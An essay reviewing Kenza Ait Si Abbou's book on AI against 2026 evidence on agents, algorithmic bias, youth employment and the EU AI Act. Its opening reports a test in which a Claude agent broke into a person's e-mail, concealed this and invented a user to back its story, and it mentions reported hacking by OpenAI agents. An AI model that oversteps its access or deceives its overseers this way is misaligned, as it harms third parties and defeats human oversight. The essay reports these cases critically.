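By the time of the lectures, there were also real cases to discuss. Christiano described one from a test that the UK government's AI Security Institute had run on Anthropic's model Claude. The agent took a harmful shortcut to complete its task. When a person got in its way, it broke into that person's e-mail, hid what it had done and invented another user to support its story, as Field reports.

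Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that OpenAI's agents also hacked other companies in the summer of 2026. They are campaigners who argue that superhuman AI would kill everybody, so they have reason to emphasize such cases, but they link to reports by OpenAI and one of the affected companies.

Ait Si Abbou could reply that people made the decisive mistakes, since they gave the agents their tasks and designed the training that produced such single-minded models. That is true, and it matters for deciding who should answer for the damage, but it is much less useful as a reason for calm. If "what we have taught them, knowingly or not" includes breaking into other people's computers against the wishes of everyone involved, then a machine that does only what we have taught it can still be dangerous.

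### Concern without panic

Ait Si Abbou gave a more careful answer after ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation. In *Interview with Kenza Ait Si Abbou* (2023), the German start-up investor HTGF asked her about people who fear a powerful, conscious AI. She said that this would not happen with the knowledge available at the time, but that it was too early to predict the coming decades. She could understand the fear, because humans are involved and have repeatedly shown that they do not always have the best intentions. But she thought people did not need to fear the technology itself.

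The distinction works for most of the AI in her first chapter. A travel site overcharges people only if a company wants it to, and in 2020 she had called AI "just a tool" that people could use for good or bad. The distinction works less well for the agents of 2026. In Christiano's example, nobody told the Claude agent to break into a stranger's e-mail. A user who chooses an agent's goal does not choose every step it takes, so the agent can do harm that neither its maker nor its user wanted.

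Another of her remarks from the same interview has held up better. She told HTGF that companies under fierce competition sometimes use the technology too soon and notice the problems only afterwards, and that generative AI was not yet mature enough for widespread use. This fear is about haste and doesn't assume that anyone means harm. She had spent years building AI systems, so her knowledge had evidently not taken away all her concern.

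Her best defence is that the title of her book only tells people not to panic. People who panic avoid a subject or believe the worst headline about it, whereas people with informed concerns can say what is wrong and what should change. For example, Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano thinks there is a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also thinks that no single current method has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. Yet he had recently joined OpenAI's board, and he proposes that the laboratories pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. To judge that proposal, people need to know roughly what a model is and how developers train it, both of which Ait Si Abbou set out to explain.

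## Bias, jobs and who is responsible

Bias is the danger of AI that made Ait Si Abbou a sought-after interviewee. It is a systematic distortion that can put some groups of people at a disadvantage. She told poco.lit. that she first noticed how widespread it was at a gathering called "Women in AI", and that she later found examples in several sectors and gave a TED talk about them. She thinks the problem is structural rather than the fault of a few prejudiced programmers, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.

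### How prejudice gets into a program

Ait Si Abbou's account of bias starts with people's habit of thinking from their own point of view and assuming that everyone else thinks the same way. Because they don't notice this assumption, they build it into a program or choose training data that contain it. Her first chapter has a good example, a phone that kept changing "Kenza" to "Kenya", although she uses it to show progress. The manufacturer presumably had nothing against Moroccan women, but the phone's dictionary contained the country and not the first name.

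Such a slip becomes dangerous when whoever makes it has power. Ait Si Abbou told poco.lit. that a prejudiced judge is very dangerous for the accused, while prejudiced parents at her son's nursery are just not nice. AI has what she calls "a quantitative power" because so many people use it. A recruiter who undervalues foreign degrees may do so 500 times a year, while a program with the same fault might do it 500,000 times. An applicant turned down by one recruiter can also usually hope that the next one thinks differently, but if both firms bought the same program, she will get the same answer from both.

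The poco.lit. interviewers complained about translation programs, which have to choose between *Wissenschaftler* and *Wissenschaftlerin* when translating "scientist" into German. Ait Si Abbou explained that the programs learned from their data to prefer the masculine, much as people pick up insensitive language from their upbringing, and that they reflect social norms. The European Commission's knowledge centre for translation and interpreting gives much the same explanation.

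But a mere reflection would be better than what the interviewers saw. Suppose 80 of every 100 mentions of scientists in the training texts are masculine. A program that always picks the likelier form will make all 100 masculine. Even the 80 may overstate the share of men, because German writers have traditionally used the masculine for mixed groups and for people whose sex they do not know. Engineers can reduce this bias without waiting for society to change, for example by making the program show both forms.

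### Would mixed teams help?

Ait Si Abbou uses the phrase "Weiße-Männer-KI" (white men's AI) in the foreword without defining it, but her interviews make its meaning fairly clear. The industry consists largely of white men, and people who resemble one another are likely to overlook the same things.

Ait Si Abbou told Wohnungswirtschaft heute that mixed teams find more bias because they bring in more perspectives. She meant a mix of skills as well as backgrounds, with sociologists as important as programmers. She said data scientists already know how to look for bias, but they mostly look for correlations that make no sense. To find discrimination, she said, they need training in its different forms, and AI can help them search the data.

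In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested part of this remedy. They asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to each write a program that predicts people's maths scores from the biographical details on a job application. Most of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, and 60 were freelancers. Each engineer applied the program to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew, producing 8.2 million predictions in all. The researchers also had the programs rate candidates who were identical except for gender.

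In *Biased Programmers or Biased Data* (2020), engineers were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups worked with biased training data, a "dataset of convenience" containing people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths. A program trained on this data is likely to learn a bigger gap between men and women than really exists.

| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
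| Biased | None | Served as the comparison |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and the engineers worked longer hours |
| Biased | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate, mainly because the predictions scattered less |
| Biased | The reminder and a plain guide to correcting the data | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it and did worse than those with only the reminder |

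Biased data caused most of the biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers putting in more effort when they had it. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of unconscious bias wrote fairer programs than the other engineers. Only 29 per cent of the engineers were women, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. The result still counts against taking "white men's AI" to mean that the men's prejudices are the main problem.

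Mixed pairs did have an advantage, for a different reason. Two men's programs tended to make the same errors, so averaging their predictions left the errors in place, while a man's and a woman's errors partly cancelled out. As an invented example, suppose one man's program rates a candidate 8 points too high and another man's rates the same candidate 4 points too high. Their average is 6 points too high. If a woman's program rates the candidate 4 points too low, averaging that rating with the first man's gives a result only 2 points too high. But if the data lead every program to rate women 10 points too low, any average will also be 10 points too low.

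The people in these pairs never worked together. The researchers combined programs that each person had written alone. Ait Si Abbou expects colleagues to talk to one another, and a sociologist in a real team might well have asked where the data came from. The engineers in the experiment had to use the data the researchers gave them. Her remedy therefore looks most promising where the team can also change its data.

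Employers can now ask a general language model to rate applicants instead of training their own program. Such a model might score women a little higher than equally qualified men, but score Black men lower than everybody else. A developer who compared only women with men would conclude that the model favoured women and might never notice the lower scores for Black men. Ait Si Abbou is therefore right that data scientists have to know the different forms of discrimination before they can find them.

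In *Wer schreibt die Zukunft?* (2025), a feminist critique of AI, Katharina Mosene looks beyond the development team. She writes that the early history of the internet was white and male, but she includes in that history how American companies commercialised the network and how platforms arranged communication to maximise engagement. A more varied team at such a platform would still have to meet the same targets.

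### Learning early and getting hired

Ait Si Abbou expects AI to change all professions "without exception" and advises readers to learn about it as soon as possible. In the foreword and the opening of the first chapter, she does not discuss what happens to people who lose their work to it. Yet she remarks there that when the transport app Jelbi confirmed her identity within seconds, no employee had been waiting for her photos. At the office she used to visit, a clerk presumably checked her identity card and driving licence. She likes machines that take over tedious tasks, as the mop did, but unlike the housewife who scrubbed the floor on her knees, the clerk was paid for the work.

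In her interviews, Ait Si Abbou usually describes people keeping their jobs and using AI to help with the work. She told Deutsche Welle that AI could write articles in a particular style, but that a human editor would still have to check them. In 2023 she told HTGF that many people in the creative industry relied on generative AI to meet their customers' ever tighter deadlines.

Payroll data from the United States partly support this view. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people, and found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

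Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the more exposed group would now have 89, which is 19 per cent fewer than the 110 in the other. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer beginners and have not dismissed more people.

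Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they take education into account, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and their sample shows a larger gap than national surveys do. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. The losses are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people use it mainly to support their own work. AI is probably part of the explanation, but nobody can yet say how large a part.

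Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in France (*Generative AI*, Banque de France, October 2026). Permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022, but total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. This does not mean that 75,000 jobs were lost, because fewer contracts are ending too, and people who stay in their jobs do not need a new contract. The French Treasury was more cautious still in June, writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, since AI is too new and firms have adopted it only modestly.

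None of this research compares workers who have learned about AI with workers who have not, so it does not test Ait Si Abbou's advice directly. The closest evidence is in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues' summary of their paper. They distinguish "codified" knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from "tacit" knowledge, which they acquire through practice and mentors. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge and has risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge.

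A popular book on AI teaches codified knowledge. A beginner who reads it will understand the machine better, but she will gain no practice at the job, which she can get only if somebody hires her. The advice to learn about AI can also help only a limited number of people. If a firm cuts its intake from ten trainees to eight, applicants who know about AI may well get the places, but if all ten applicants know about it, two will still be turned away.

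Learning early is therefore sensible advice for an individual, but it is a poor answer to the listener who once asked Ait Si Abbou what people were supposed to do if her software replaced them. The advice should be more useful to people who already have a job, particularly if they have a say in whether their employer uses AI to assist or replace them.

### Who has to answer for the machine?

Ait Si Abbou holds developers, companies and users responsible. Developers have to answer for technology because they make it. Companies have the same social responsibility for digital products as for any others. Users share the responsibility because some systems keep learning from them after release. She told poco.lit. that society is therefore "just as responsible as the development team", and that people who know this have to think about the consequences of every like they give. She is sure that some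 of them find this exhausting.

Calling users "just as responsible" goes too far, judging by her own comparison of the judge with the nursery parents. One like among a million hardly changes what a program recommends, whereas the company decides whether the program learns from likes at all and sets its goal. Users have a large influence collectively, but they have difficulty coordinating.

Ait Si Abbou is in this weak position herself in the first chapter, where she writes that the travel portals' algorithms never stop learning about her, "und dagegen kann ich wenig tun" (and there is little I can do about it). Most other customers can hardly do more than she can, since she manages AI systems. She does have a choice about cookies, which she credits to the EU's data protection regulation because it obliges websites to offer one.

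Her division also leaves out people who neither build a system nor use it. A job applicant may not know that a program sorted her CV, and nothing she clicks on will make it fairer.

In the 2020 interview, Deutsche Welle asked Ait Si Abbou what to do if populists and autocrats abuse AI. She answered that AI was "just a tool", that we were responsible for using it properly, and that the laws of the analogue world also applied in the digital one. She also saw no need for a new digital ethics, and said companies should build people's existing ethical judgements into their products from the design phase.

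Much of this is right. An employer who rejects applicants because they are women breaks the law whether a clerk or a program makes the decision. Calling AI a tool also keeps the responsibility with people. Even when an AI agent takes a harmful step that nobody chose, a court will have to find a person or a company to pay for the damage.

It is hard to find out whether a program has discriminated. A court cannot question the weights of a neural network as it would a clerk, and a rejected applicant sees only her own result. To detect discrimination, somebody has to run the program on many candidates who differ in one respect, as Cowgill and colleagues did, but outsiders seldom have the access to do this. An old prohibition may therefore be of little use without new duties to test programs and keep records.

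Ait Si Abbou herself gave another argument for such duties. She warned HTGF in 2023 that fierce competition brings technology into use too soon, that companies notice problems with bias and privacy only afterwards, and that too great a focus on profit speeds everything up. She advised start-ups to be aware of AI's power and act responsibly. But a start-up that spends six months testing its program for bias may lose its customers to one that skips the tests. A rule that binds both removes that disadvantage.

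### The AI Act in late 2026

The EU has tried to write such rules in its AI Act, which the European Commission, in *AI Act*, calls the first legal framework on AI. The Act regulates systems by the risks they pose. It was published in July 2024, already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

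The Act classes programs that sort job applications as high-risk. The duties it sets for such programs include managing risks, checking the training data and providing for human oversight, so much of what Ait Si Abbou asks of developers becomes compulsory. The Act also encourages mixed development teams, but only through voluntary codes of conduct.

Employers and software makers were due to start meeting these duties in August 2026, but in June the European Parliament adopted a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that delayed them. The new deadline for hiring programs and other listed uses is 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*; for some other high-risk systems it is August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system still took effect on 2 August 2026. An applicant can therefore expect a firm's chatbot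 to identify itself as a machine, but the strict rules won't cover the program that ranks her CV until December 2027.

Meredith Broussard argues in *More than a Glitch*, her book about bias in technology, that governments should make bias a priority when they regulate AI, according to a review by Lütz (2024). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the EU AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems. She argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Omnibus amendments were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. But Philip Haynes notes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that they also simplified the duties of smaller organisations and extended the restrictions on harmful uses such as intimate deepfakes made without consent.

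Ait Si Abbou's 2020 view is easier to reconcile with the Act than it first appears. Fairness and privacy are much older than computers, so the Act needs few new ethical principles. It mainly adds procedures, such as checking the training data before a product goes on sale, which is roughly when she wanted ethics to be considered. Her view would conflict with the Act only if she had meant that existing laws were sufficient, but she said only that they apply.

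The Act and Ait Si Abbou differ more over users. The Act puts most of its duties on the companies that make AI systems or use them in their business, whereas Ait Si Abbou gives the public an equal share of the responsibility. The Act's approach is better for hiring programs, because applicants cannot correct them. Her appeal to the public makes more sense for social media feeds and translation programs, which learn from what millions of people click on and write.
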